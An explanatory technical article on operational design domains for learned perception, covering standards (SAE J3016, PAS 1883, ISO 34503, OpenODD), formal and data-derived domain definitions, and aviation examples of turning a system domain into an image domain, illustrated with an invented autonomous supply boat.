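# Operational design domains for learned perception, and how departures from them are detected

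## What an operational design domain is, and why learned perception needs one

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. These can include place, weather, light, time of day, speed and traffic. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards association for the vehicle industry, gives two examples: a slow self-driving shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for divided four-lane roads in dry conditions only. Engineers of ships, trains and farm robots have since adopted the term from road vehicles.

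The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, in which SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The first edition, in 2014, instead used "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The 2016 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, made ODD the preferred term for many of these uses. The 2018 edition advised against "driving mode" for this purpose because it is imprecise and leaves out many of the conditions that matter.

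SAE International's *J3016* (2021) keeps the 2018 wording, defining an ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. A feature has a single ODD, however many variables it includes, and according to the 2018 edition the feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. Levels 1 to 4 have an ODD, while Level 5 has none, which means that the system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

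The term is also on its way into law. The United Nations (2026) has circulated a draft regulation on the approval of automated driving systems that will count as adopted unless states object within six months, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers operational design domains. (The international code for autonomous ships has a definition of its own, which differs from SAE's.)

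### The operational domain, the ODD and the present moment

SAE's definition names the conditions a system is meant for, but not the larger set they come from. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) criticizes this omission and the lack of definitions for "operating condition" and "restriction". He starts from the operational domain, which consists of the terrain, infrastructure, environmental phenomena and traffic that vehicles can meet where they travel. The ODD is the subset of this domain in which a specific system is designed to operate safely. On this view, replacing a sensor changes the system's ODD but not the operational domain, which is a property of the place.

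In an invented example, a twelve-metre supply boat runs without a crew between a harbour and some islands. A trained detector must find other craft in images from the boat's forward camera. The boat's operational domain is all the conditions that can occur in the archipelago, including January gales, night and thick fog. Its ODD is much smaller, covering only the marked route in daylight, with visibility of at least 2 kilometres and waves of no more than 1 metre.

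The current conditions are one point in the operational domain: 14:20, off the breakwater, with visibility of 6 kilometres and waves of 40 centimetres. Shakeri writes the present value of a condition $A$ as $\mathcal{I}_A(t, x, y)$, its value at time $t$ and position $(x, y)$. People settle the ODD before the trip, but the present values change by the minute, so something on board has to determine them before anyone can tell whether the boat is inside its ODD.

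Even then the comparison is not always strict. According to a note in the 2021 edition, a short-lived change in conditions need not count as an "ODD exit". The note's example is a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature steers by a digital map or by the car in front, and the trip continues. When they fade again for longer, the feature prompts the human to take over. This exception is sensible for lane lines, but it fits poorly with the rule that every variable must meet its criterion. It also leaves the system to determine when the domain has ended, even though the domain describes that system's limits.

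### What a trained detector does

An object detector takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "motorboat", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To build one, people draw and label boxes by hand on thousands of images, and a training procedure then adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its boxes come close to the hand-drawn ones. No programmer writes the resulting function from pixels to boxes, and nobody can check it by reading through it.

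An engineer next picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Errors remain in both directions. A missed object is a real craft without a box. A false detection is a box without a real craft, perhaps on a wave crest or a reflection. Two ratios measure them on test images where people have already marked the right answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

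Here $TP$ is the number of correct boxes, $FP$ the number of false detections and $FN$ the number of missed objects. Suppose the test images for the supply boat contain 200 craft, and the detector draws 180 boxes, 160 of them correct. Precision is 160/180, or 89%, and recall is 160/200, or 80%. With a lower threshold, the detector usually finds more of the 40 missed craft but also draws more false boxes, so raising recall generally lowers precision.

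A detector's confidence score may not match the probability that a detection is correct. Far fewer than 90% of the boxes that score 0.9 may be right, especially on unfamiliar images. The detector also gives no score to a craft it misses, so a display can be full of high-scoring boxes while an undetected kayak is dead ahead.

Precision and recall also depend on the source of the images. The training distribution is the source of the training images: the cameras, harbours and months they came from, and the habits of the people who chose and labelled them. The test figures are a fair estimate of performance at sea if the boat's images there come from the same source, but they are not guaranteed to hold otherwise. Developers have only samples from the distribution, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that the sampling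 may introduce systematic differences as well as ordinary uncertainty.

Average scores can also hide a complete failure on a rare class. If kayaks make up 1% of the labelled craft, a detector that misses every kayak loses only one percentage point of recall. Standard training has the same problem because, as Abrecht and colleagues note, it typically gives each example equal weight, even though some errors do far more harm than others.

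### Why the ODD carries more weight here

With ordinary software, an engineer can usually write down the required behaviour and check the program against it. If a vessel must never exceed 10 knots, testers can command 9.9 and 10.1 knots and check that the limit holds. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for recognising a boat in an image. A boat may appear as a white hull, a sail seen edge-on, or two heads and a paddle just above the water, and any list of such descriptions leaves out most of what a camera will record.

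People who build these systems for cars report the same difficulty. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies. One rejected the classical approach, in which engineers break requirements down into ever smaller ones, because requirements could never capture how an autonomous vehicle behaves. Another asked what it would mean for the data to cover "children", whether to divide them by the size of the box around them, by the surroundings or by what is inside the box, and how anyone would know that the variety was sufficient. The researchers recruited this small group from the Swedish car industry and their own contacts, so the number of people who held each view is weak evidence of how common it is. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, similarly argue that a description of a road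 junction can list the lights, signs and lanes, then the weather and illumination, then colours and textures, but that at the level of pixels the combinations are practically infinite and detailed specification is impossible.

To make the case for safety, developers state the operating conditions, collect images under those conditions, train the detector on some of the images and measure its performance on the rest. They then claim that the measured performance will hold wherever the conditions hold. In Abrecht and colleagues' account, the ODD determines how data is collected, and recording in the real world captures fine detail that nobody could have listed. One of the practitioners said that when the model does badly in some part of the ODD, such as at night or in snow, engineers select more samples from that part.

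Under guidance from the University of York, a developer making such a claim must show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the defined conditions may need to restrict them further.

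Weather and geography are side conditions for the speed limiter, but for the detector they are most of what anyone can say in advance about the inputs on which its 80% recall is supposed to hold. They describe those inputs only loosely. An enormous range of images would fit daylight, 2 kilometres of visibility and 1-metre waves, and the training set contains a tiny part of that range.

### Two hard cases

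On a clear July morning, with flat water and visibility of 10 kilometres, the supply boat encounters a drifting sauna, a timber hut on pontoons. None of the detector's training images contain a floating sauna, and the detector does not draw a box around this one.

The detector is wrong even though the boat is inside its ODD by SAE's definition. That definition concerns the conditions the designers had in mind, and every condition they wrote down holds.

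Unfamiliar objects make errors more likely, but not certain. Abrecht and colleagues stress that a network may give the right output for something it has never been trained on, and that even a wrong output can be harmless. In their example, if a network mistakes an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop for a different sign that also means stop, the car still stops. Likewise, if a boat's network labels a sauna on the water "motorboat", the boat will still steer around it.

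The designers could have excluded floating saunas from the ODD, since SAE's definition allows conditions about the presence or absence of particular traffic, but only if they had thought of saunas beforehand. New things keep appearing, such as the electric scooters that Abrecht and colleagues mention. Many datasets for training detectors do not include them, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Excluding saunas would also be circular, because the boat would have to detect a sauna to determine that the sauna had put it outside its ODD.

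Shakeri's own road example shows how easily this can happen. In words, his system may drive on motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", which can be checked on a map. In symbols, the condition becomes that no pedestrian is present at that time and place, which can only be checked by perception. If a person strays onto the motorway, they are a hazard the system must handle inside its ODD under the first version, but their presence puts the car outside its ODD under the second. With enough exclusions of the second kind, a manufacturer could ensure that no failure ever occurred inside the ODD without reducing the number of collisions.

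In the other case, the boat is outside its ODD but the detector's output is correct. Fog reduces visibility to 600 metres, well below the limit, and the detector still draws a tight box around a ferry 400 metres away, with a confidence of 0.93.

Finding a ferry in fog doesn't show that the limit was wrong, because a ferry is large and dark, and the detector could still miss a kayak at the same distance. Nobody has measured this detector's recall in fog. The limit may also have nothing to do with the camera. The 2018 edition of J3016 notes that restrictions on where a vehicle operates can also reflect the design of the vehicle itself. SAE applies similar reasoning to its levels, which express what the manufacturer intended, so a level 5 feature does not drop to level 4 because it meets one road it can't handle. Similarly, one successful afternoon doesn't add fog to the ODD. The boat's owners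 could add it by collecting images in fog, measuring recall on small craft in them, and moving the limit if the result is good enough.

A model can therefore fail on an input inside the ODD and correctly handle one outside it. Researchers who build monitors use the term "model scope" for the inputs that a particular model gets acceptably right.

Excluding fog that the detector could have handled makes a system less useful, and such limits have been a commercial problem for car makers. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes systems that let the driver look away from the road but, until recently, worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. They cost €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched themselves off. Mercedes-Benz has since raised its limit to 95 km/h in Germany, but S&P Global expects the company to drop the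 system from the new versions of two of its models this year, and BMW is discontinuing its system in the 7 Series. The narrow domain is only one of the reasons given, along with hardware cost, liability and slow regulation.

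## How conditions are written down as attributes, ranges and combinations

Writing an ODD starts with deciding which conditions to name. For road vehicles, standards bodies have drawn up taxonomies that name the attributes, sort them into branches and attach units to many of them. The British standards body BSI's PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), has three branches. Scenery is everything that does not move, such as road types, lane widths, junctions and tunnels. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself, whose speed is one of the attributes.

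Most of what affects a camera is in the environmental branch:

| Attribute | What the developer states | Bands on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Average speed over a stated period (2 to 10 minutes recommended) and gusts, in m/s | Beaufort scale; a strong breeze is 10.8 to 13.8 |
| Rain | Intensity in mm/h, with the period and area it refers to | Light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, then cloudburst |
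| Snowfall | Visibility, where snow alone reduces it | Light above 1 km, moderate 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog, dust, smoke | Visibility in metres, as the path over which a light beam falls to 5% of its original strength | None |
| Ambient light | Illuminance in lux | Day above 2,000, night below 1, low light between |
| Sun | Elevation in degrees, and position relative to the vehicle | In front, behind, left, right |
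| Cloud | Eighths of the sky covered | Clear 0 to 1, overcast 8, partly cloudy between |

A limit can be ambiguous even when it has a unit. Rain can change within seconds and within tens of metres, so Khastgir requires the period and area over which it is measured. An hourly average of 10 mm/h could mean fifty dry minutes and ten minutes at 60 mm/h, which is in the "violent" band. Yet one of the worked examples in the same document, for a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, allows rain up to 10 mm/h and wind up to 15 m/s without giving an averaging period for either.

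PAS 1883 fed into an international standard, ISO 34503. The first edition of that standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets requirements for the taxonomy and for the format of a definition, but not for testing or monitoring the attributes. According to BSI (2025), the current PAS 1883:2025 is now guidance on applying the ISO standard, with further examples and without the content that the ISO text superseded. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users.

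In April 2025, ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, its standard for ODD definitions that software can process (ASAM, 2025). The standard consists of a data model and instructions for writing the model out as YAML (a plain-text format of names and values), as a spreadsheet, or in the language ASAM uses for test scenarios. Developers build a definition from modular rules that include or exclude particular conditions, and they can translate it from one format into another. The model also covers the operational domain and the current conditions, so a monitor and a test plan can use the same vocabulary as the ODD. ASAM's earlier concept paper had asked for descriptions that are measurable, verifiable, and readable by people and machines.

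The choice of attributes was still unsettled shortly before the ISO standard appeared. DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, compared national and international approaches and found that all of them describe the fixed surroundings, typically road geometry, but only some include visibility and traffic density in the ODD. For a system that depends on a camera, leaving out visibility would remove one of the few attributes that directly and physically affect the image.

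### The domain as a set

Shakeri turns such a list into mathematics. Each attribute $A_i$ has a set $\mathcal{D}_i$ of possible values, which may be three road types or all the real numbers. The operational domain contains every way of picking one value per attribute:

$$OD = \mathcal{D}_1 \times \mathcal{D}_2 \times \dots \times \mathcal{D}_n$$

A statement compares one attribute with a fixed value, and a specification joins statements with "and" and "not". The ODD is the set of elements of the operational domain that satisfy the specification:

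$$ODD = \{x \in OD : \text{Spec}(x) = \text{true}\}$$

For the supply boat, leaving aside the marked route, the specification is

$$(\text{light} = \text{day}) \wedge (\text{visibility} \ge 2\ \text{km}) \wedge (\text{waves} \le 1\ \text{m}).$$

The specification is a short list of statements, but it usually defines an ODD with infinitely many elements. The product of the attribute ranges also contains combinations that never occur, such as midnight in the archipelago with the sun 40 degrees above the horizon. These are harmless in the definition, but they inflate any count of what remains to be tested.

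### Attributes that the specification leaves out

The boat's specification doesn't mention wind. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an unmentioned attribute may take any value, so the boat may sail in a gale as long as the islands keep the waves below a metre. Shakeri mentions that stricter assumptions are possible but doesn't work them out. The strictest would allow no value of an unmentioned attribute, and a milder one would allow only values on an agreed default list.

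Some example definitions in PAS 1883 omit relevant conditions, so what they permit depends on whether unlisted conditions are allowed or excluded. The Olympic Park definition allows moderate snow, which by definition can cut visibility to 500 metres, but has no entry for fog that reduces visibility by the same amount. A definition can also leave gaps within a single attribute. Another example allows motorways, A-roads and B-roads and forbids minor roads, but does not mention slip roads, which are a separate type in the taxonomy. If unlisted road types are excluded, the car could drive on a motorway but could not take a slip road to leave it.

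One of Khastgir's rules requires a developer who names only a higher-level attribute to comply with everything below it, mentioned or not. Allowing "intersections" therefore commits the developer to T-junctions, Y-junctions, staggered junctions and crossroads.

The permissive reading, which allows any value of an unlisted attribute, seems the worse default for a trained detector, because unlisted attributes are likely to be untested too. But a fully restrictive reading is unusable because no list is complete. A boat whose list omitted water temperature, for example, could not leave harbour until someone added it. A workable compromise is to fix the taxonomy first and require an entry for every attribute in it, even if the entry is "any value", so that a reviewer can see any omission.

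### Why separate ranges fail

A specification with one range per numerical attribute describes a box. Several attributes reach their limits together at its corners, where test data is often sparsest.

Suppose the boat's developers have good results from three trips. On the first, the sun was 5 degrees above the horizon, but the evening was calm and the sun was astern. On the second, the wind blew at 12 m/s at noon, with the sun off to one side. On the third, the boat headed straight towards a high sun on a still July day. Low sun, strong wind and a heading towards the sun have each been tested, and separate ranges would allow all three at once. But heading into the sunset over rough water may fill the lower half of the image with glitter. Nobody has seen the detector work in those conditions, and the earlier trips give little reason to expect it to.

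The number of such gaps grows quickly. Ten attributes with five bins each have only 50 bins between them, but they have

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

combinations. Five trips could tick all 50 bins, if the first trip fell in the first bin of every attribute, the second trip in the second bin, and so on. That would leave 9,765,620 combinations untried. At one minute each, they would take more than 18 years.

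Many of these combinations cannot occur, and most of the rest are probably harmless, but developers can't tell which from the count. They can settle for covering every set of three bins from different attributes. There are 15,000 such sets, and one trip with fixed conditions covers 120, so the work becomes manageable. These sets would include the windy sunset, but testing them could miss a failure that needs four conditions together. Khastgir advises developers to consider the combined effect of weather attributes, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, but leaves them to find the combinations that matter.

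### Writing combinations by hand

The simplest way to write a combination of conditions is a rule that names two attributes. In Khastgir's example, a vehicle may drive at 70 mph when it is dry and at 40 mph in rain. A checklist with one row per attribute can easily miss this dependency, whereas a text can state it as an exception. But a text can also leave out limits. The Olympic Park checklist permits snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", while the text version of the same domain permits both without qualification.

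Shakeri's grammar can express some constraints on combinations of parameters, such as "not (rain and speed above 40 mph)", although he leaves conditional statements to later work. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) write in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that his formalization cannot handle such constraints, which seems too strong.

The grammar cannot compare one attribute with another. A rule that the boat must steer at least 45 degrees away from the sun limits the angle between the boat's heading and the sun's bearing, not either one alone, so the developers would have to add that angle as a new attribute. Khastgir's sun position attribute, which has four values, is a coarse version of that angle.

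The rules can come from measurements. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri start from the whole operational domain and remove the unsafe parts. Their example is a lane-keeping system that a United Nations regulation allows to drive at up to 130 km/h. At that speed, it must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. In a driving simulator, a camera detected objects up to 204.8 metres away by day but only 135.0 metres away at night. Adding a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, raised the night range to 193.4 metres.

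The regulation sets the required range according to speed, so a system using only the camera would naturally need a lower speed limit at night. Eichenseer and colleagues instead add a statement that forbids night operation "up to speed of 130 km/h", which, read literally, rules out night driving at every speed at which the system operates. The ranges also come from simulated scenes, so they illustrate the procedure but are weak evidence about any real camera.

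Rules are readable, and an engineer can give a reason for each, but someone has to think of them. When every attribute is a number, a set of linear inequalities $Ax \le b$ is more compact. It describes a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. For example, one inequality could require an extra 200 metres of visibility for each knot of speed, which cuts a corner off the box formed by the separate ranges for visibility and speed.

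A polytope has flat sides, and a convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Suppose the boat's owners approve it for midday, with the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, and later for night, with the sun 20 degrees below it. If the other attributes are equal, a convex domain must also include sunset. Combining several polytopes avoids this, and Christensen and colleagues describe non-convex domains this way.

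Fuzzy membership replaces the hard edge of a range with a gradual one, which suits conditions such as haze. A visibility of 1.9 kilometres that a hard limit would exclude might instead count as 0.9 inside the domain. But designers often combine attributes by taking the lowest membership. A low sun, a strong wind and a heading towards the sun that score 0.9 each then also score 0.9 together, even if the combination is harder for perception than any one of them alone.

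Developers can also divide the domain into small sub-domains, sometimes called micro-ODDs, each with its own limits and test results. The boat might have one for the harbour at 5 knots, one for the open route with the sun behind or to the side, and one for the open route towards the sun. This deals well with the sunset, but it requires more test campaigns and rules for switching between sub-domains during a trip.

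### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center derive the boundary from records of operation instead. Each record is a point with one coordinate per attribute, such as a sun elevation of 5 degrees, a wind of 12 m/s and a visibility of 6 kilometres, and is labelled as inside or outside the domain. The method sets aside some inside records for later and merges those that the recording equipment could not distinguish. It then rescales the attributes to comparable ranges and uses each remaining inside record as an anchor point $x_i$.

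Around every anchor the method places a bell-shaped function, the local affinity. With $w_{ik}$ for the width around anchor $i$ along attribute $k$, it is

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{w_{ik}^2}\right).$$

The value is 1 at the anchor, about 0.61 one width away along a single attribute, and about 0.14 two widths away. The data determine the widths. An anchor in a crowded region gets a width close to the maximum, which for $N$ anchors is $\sqrt{\ln N}$ times the median distance between nearest neighbours. An isolated anchor gets a much smaller width, so a single record from a storm extends the domain very little beyond the conditions in that record.

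The local affinities then combine into one number for any condition $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If a condition is near two anchors, with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, and far from all others, the combined value is $1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$. The two anchors together support the condition more than either does alone, and the total never exceeds 1.

Many weak affinities can also add up to a strong one. A hundred anchors that contribute only 0.05 each give $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 0.994, so a condition well outside a dense cloud of records could still score almost 1. Christensen and colleagues saw this effect in a synthetic test with fixed widths, where adding anchors moved the farthest wrongly included point from 1.03 to 3.43 units beyond the true boundary. With widths that shrink as the data become denser, the distance fell to 0.10.

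Next, the developer chooses a maximum affinity for known outside points, say 0.01. The method finds the outside point with the highest affinity and the anchor that contributes most to that affinity, then shrinks that anchor's bell by a fixed factor. It repeats this until every outside point is below the maximum, and Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends. The correction is guaranteed only at the recorded outside points, so an unsafe region that contains none of them can remain inside the domain.

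The last step sets the threshold $\zeta$, the lowest affinity that counts as inside, using the inside records set aside at the start. Suppose there are 99 of these records and the developer accepts wrongly excluding 10% of inside conditions. The threshold is then the tenth-lowest affinity. If future inside conditions come from the same source as these records, each has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. This calibration doesn't limit how often the method wrongly includes a condition. The affinity of 0.8 from the example would be inside with a threshold of 0.5 but outside with the thresholds near 0.99 from the aviation tests.

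### What the tests found

The synthetic tests compared the kernel method with the convex hull, the smallest convex region around all the anchors, on regions with known boundaries and 1,000 anchors each. The score was the area shared by the estimated and true regions divided by the total area they covered, so 1 is a perfect match. At a threshold of 0.5, the kernel method scored 0.855 on a domain of two separate discs, where the hull scored 0.488, and 0.775 on a banana shape, where the hull scored 0.338. On a ring the scores were almost equal, at 0.892 and 0.898, but the hull filled in the hole, while the kernel method's errors formed a thin band along the edges.

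The hull is a weak baseline. Ranking points by their distance to nearby anchors was nearly as accurate as the kernel method on all four two-dimensional shapes, and a standard density estimate did slightly better. Christensen and colleagues argue for the kernel method mainly on the grounds that the same records always produce the same domain, whatever order they arrive in, and that the constraint on known outside points comes with a proof. They do not claim that it is more accurate than such methods.

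The method did much worse with five attributes than with two. At the same threshold of 0.5, it wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. Calibrating the threshold helps, because the informative values with five attributes lie very close to 1. Still, a domain for a boat's camera could easily have ten attributes, and the scores measured with two may not hold there.

The aviation tests used two experimental systems that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft, a vertical one that advises climbing or descending and a horizontal one that advises turning. The tests used 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, with a million test points for each. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD, compared with 79% of all test points for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. However, at the threshold calibrated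 for 10% wrong exclusions, the method accepted only 59% and 46%, respectively, of the test points inside the known ODD.

These figures are compatible with the 10% budget because the budget applies to conditions like the recorded ones, while the test points also covered large parts of the known ODD where no flights had been recorded.

In a separate test, the researchers removed a dangerous region from the vertical system's domain. In this region, two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of new points from the region. The kernel method wrongly included 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was given the region's recorded points as examples of points outside the domain.

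Those systems receive a few numbers, such as vertical separation and time to closest approach, which are also the attributes of the domain. An affinity therefore gives information about the network's actual input. For a detector on a boat, sun elevation and wind speed only describe the scene in front of the camera, and limits on the images themselves must be worked out separately.

### Where the system has been and where it is safe

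A domain fitted to past data covers the conditions the system has operated in, which may not be the conditions in which it is safe. Suppose the supply boat has crossed the same strait at sunset 200 times and its detector missed a kayak on 30 of those crossings. Unless someone labels these records as outside the domain, they become a dense group of anchors, and the sunset crossing falls deep inside it. A quiet bay that the boat has never visited stays outside, even if it would be easy for the detector.

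Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD reflects where operational data are dense, that unsafe conditions in the records remain inside it, and that showing safety within the domain is a separate task. They present the result as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case and as a support for expert judgement. They have not tested what happens when records carry wrong labels or when conditions change between development and use. The limits they acknowledge are hard to reconcile with their description of the affinity, in the same paper, as "a measure of proximity to known safe conditions", which is accurate only if someone has checked that the anchors were safe.

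Better labels would address part of the objection. If the boat's developers accepted a record as an anchor only after checking the detector's boxes against what was on the water, the fitted domain would be closer to the conditions where the detector works. But this requires checked images, which are scarce. It also reverses the usual order of work, in which the ODD comes before the data.

The method is more convincing as a check on a hand-written domain. The boat's separate ranges allow the windy run into the sunset, but the affinity of that combination would be close to zero because no anchor lies near it. The developers could then test the combination or exclude it with a rule.

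## How a domain for the whole system becomes a domain for images

The supply boat's ODD covers daylight, visibility and waves, but the detector on board receives these conditions only as pixels. The developers therefore have to describe two domains, the conditions in which the boat may operate and the images on which the learned component (the trained model with its own pre- and post-processing) has to work. Aviation engineers have set out in some detail how to get from the first to the second, because their regulator asks for a domain for the component itself.

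### EASA's definition and the unfinished rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted SAE's definition and applied it to the learned component instead of the vehicle. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) quotes the version in the second issue of the agency's concept paper on AI. It defines an ODD as the set of conditions for which developers have designed a particular "AI/ML constituent" (the aviation term for the learned component) to work as intended. Cappi and colleagues attribute the change to the need to set requirements on the data that the component learns from and later receives.

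The definition applies at a different level from SAE's but keeps most of its vocabulary. Its examples of restrictions are still environment, geography and time of day, none of which is a property of an image. It omits SAE's clause on the presence or absence of particular traffic, but its list is open-ended, so a developer could restore such a condition.

The rules around this definition are still in draft. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024 and its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The comment period for the proposal closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet answered the comments in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation. EASA also opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment until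 12 August, which extends the guidance to operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026).

SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, are also preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on developing aircraft systems with machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), listed a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases due in mid-2027. The engineers whose work is described next had only drafts of the standard to work from.

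### From a landing approach to a set of images

Cappi and colleagues, who work at Airbus, the French railways and several research bodies, designed a dataset for vision-based landing. A camera in the aircraft's nose photographs the runway, and the system works out the aircraft's position from the image. At the level of the system, their ODD is a "landing approach cone", consisting of six ranges:

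| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Sideways angle of the approach path | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw (heading relative to the runway) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

Next, the team divides the task into three stages. The first uses a detector to draw a box around the runway, the second finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and the third uses ordinary geometry to calculate a position from the corners. The rest of their work covers only the detector.

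The team then adds conditions to the system's ODD to account for the detector's weaknesses. An object detector can't tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft is meant to land on, so the aircraft must be in the approach cone of only one runway. That runway must have the standard stripes at its start and be fully visible in the image.

The first translation into images defines the detector's domain as the infinite set of all images that a camera could capture during landings on an extremely large set of runways. Cappi and colleagues call this definition "unexploitable", so they use geometry and then expert knowledge to get one that a developer can check.

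The geometry consists of two standard matrices. The extrinsic matrix converts a runway corner's position in the world into a position relative to the camera, and the intrinsic matrix converts that into pixel coordinates. For an object of width $W$ facing the camera at distance $Z$, the width in the image is

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Take a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a runway 45 metres wide. The aiming point is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, so an aircraft 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) from the aiming point is 5,256 metres from the start, which appears 17 pixels wide. At half a nautical mile it appears 144 pixels wide. Ten degrees of yaw move the runway about 350 pixels sideways. In this way, limits on the aircraft's position become limits on the size and place of the box.

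Working through the projection can also expose contradictions in the ODD. The near end of the cone is 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from the aiming point. By then the aircraft has passed the start of the runway, so a forward camera cannot show the whole runway. Under Cappi and colleagues' definitions, the last part of the cone therefore conflicts with the condition that the runway be fully visible.

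Geometry doesn't cover what the runway looks like, so the team asks experts which features a person uses to recognise one. They sort the answers by how much the detector should depend on them:

- Primary concepts are essential, such as the four-sided shape, a clear edge against the surroundings and the main markings.
- Secondary concepts help but may be absent, such as a control tower, taxiways or tyre marks.
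- Tertiary concepts should make no difference, such as the colour of the vegetation or nearby mountains.
- Quaternary concepts count against a runway, such as cars and a central divider, which suggest a motorway.

Engineers can compare these lists with the parts of an image that a trained detector relied on. If a correct detection depended on the colour of the grass, the detector has learned a bias, and the team may have to change the training data. The lists depend on distance, though, because the stripes may be invisible from several kilometres away. A motorway may then have every primary feature that the camera can still resolve. Cappi and colleagues also give no measurable limit for concepts such as "a clear edge", so engineers can use these concepts to choose images, but not to determine whether a particular image is in the domain.

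### What the dataset must satisfy

The image-level domain then leads to requirements on the dataset. Cappi and colleagues take four from the draft standard and related guidance. The source of the images must suit the task. The images must cover the ODD (completeness), and their features must fill the specified ranges and follow the specified distributions (representativeness). The labels must be accurate.

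The first of these requirements changed the ODD again. Labelling enough real photographs would have cost too much, so the team generated images with Google Earth Studio. It could not produce bad weather or realistic nights, so they restricted the ODD to clear daylight. This was honest, but the limit came from the image generator, not from anything known about the detector. After they added a flight simulator that could render other weather and lighting, they considered the restriction obsolete. The suitability of the image source depends on how synthetic images compare with real ones, which they left for future work.

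To check completeness, the team plotted the aircraft positions and the airports, and found that the positions filled the cone and the airports were spread around the world. To check representativeness, they compared the training set with the test set. The boxes had similar positions, shapes and sizes in both, although large boxes, which occur close to the runway, were rare. This comparison shows that the training set is representative only if the test set represents the ODD, which the team assumed. Two sets from the same generator can match each other and still omit the same conditions.

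EASA requires more than these plots provide. As Stefani (2026) summarizes the requirement, the applicant must prove that it has verified the system across all relevant operating conditions. Stefani sees a fundamental gap between an ODD, which is often "a mere list", and a practical demonstration of coverage.

### The same steps for a drone detector

Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, followed a similar route for a ground system that watches for intruding drones. A radar finds objects in the sky, and a detector working on camera images confirms what they are. The team began with concrete stories from domain experts and ended with numbers about pixels:

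| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Operational scenario | 2 pm in winter under a clear sky; a small drone 450 metres away approaches from the left at 1 m/s, with the sun in view |
| Elements | Fixed: buildings lower than 15 metres, the sun. Moving: the drone |
| Attributes and permitted values | Drone size 0.5 to 1 metre; time 6 am to 10 pm; light from sunny to slightly cloudy |
| Image properties | Size and position of the object in pixels, mean brightness, coarseness of the background |
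| Dataset requirements | Objects spread evenly over the image; 95% of them in the lower part of the size range |

Some image properties are projections of system conditions, as with the runway, while others come from design decisions. The radar would normally point the camera at the object, which would put most drones near the centre of the image. Belcaid and colleagues chose not to rely on the radar and required drone positions to be spread evenly across the image, because a detector tuned to the centre might miss a drone at the edge.

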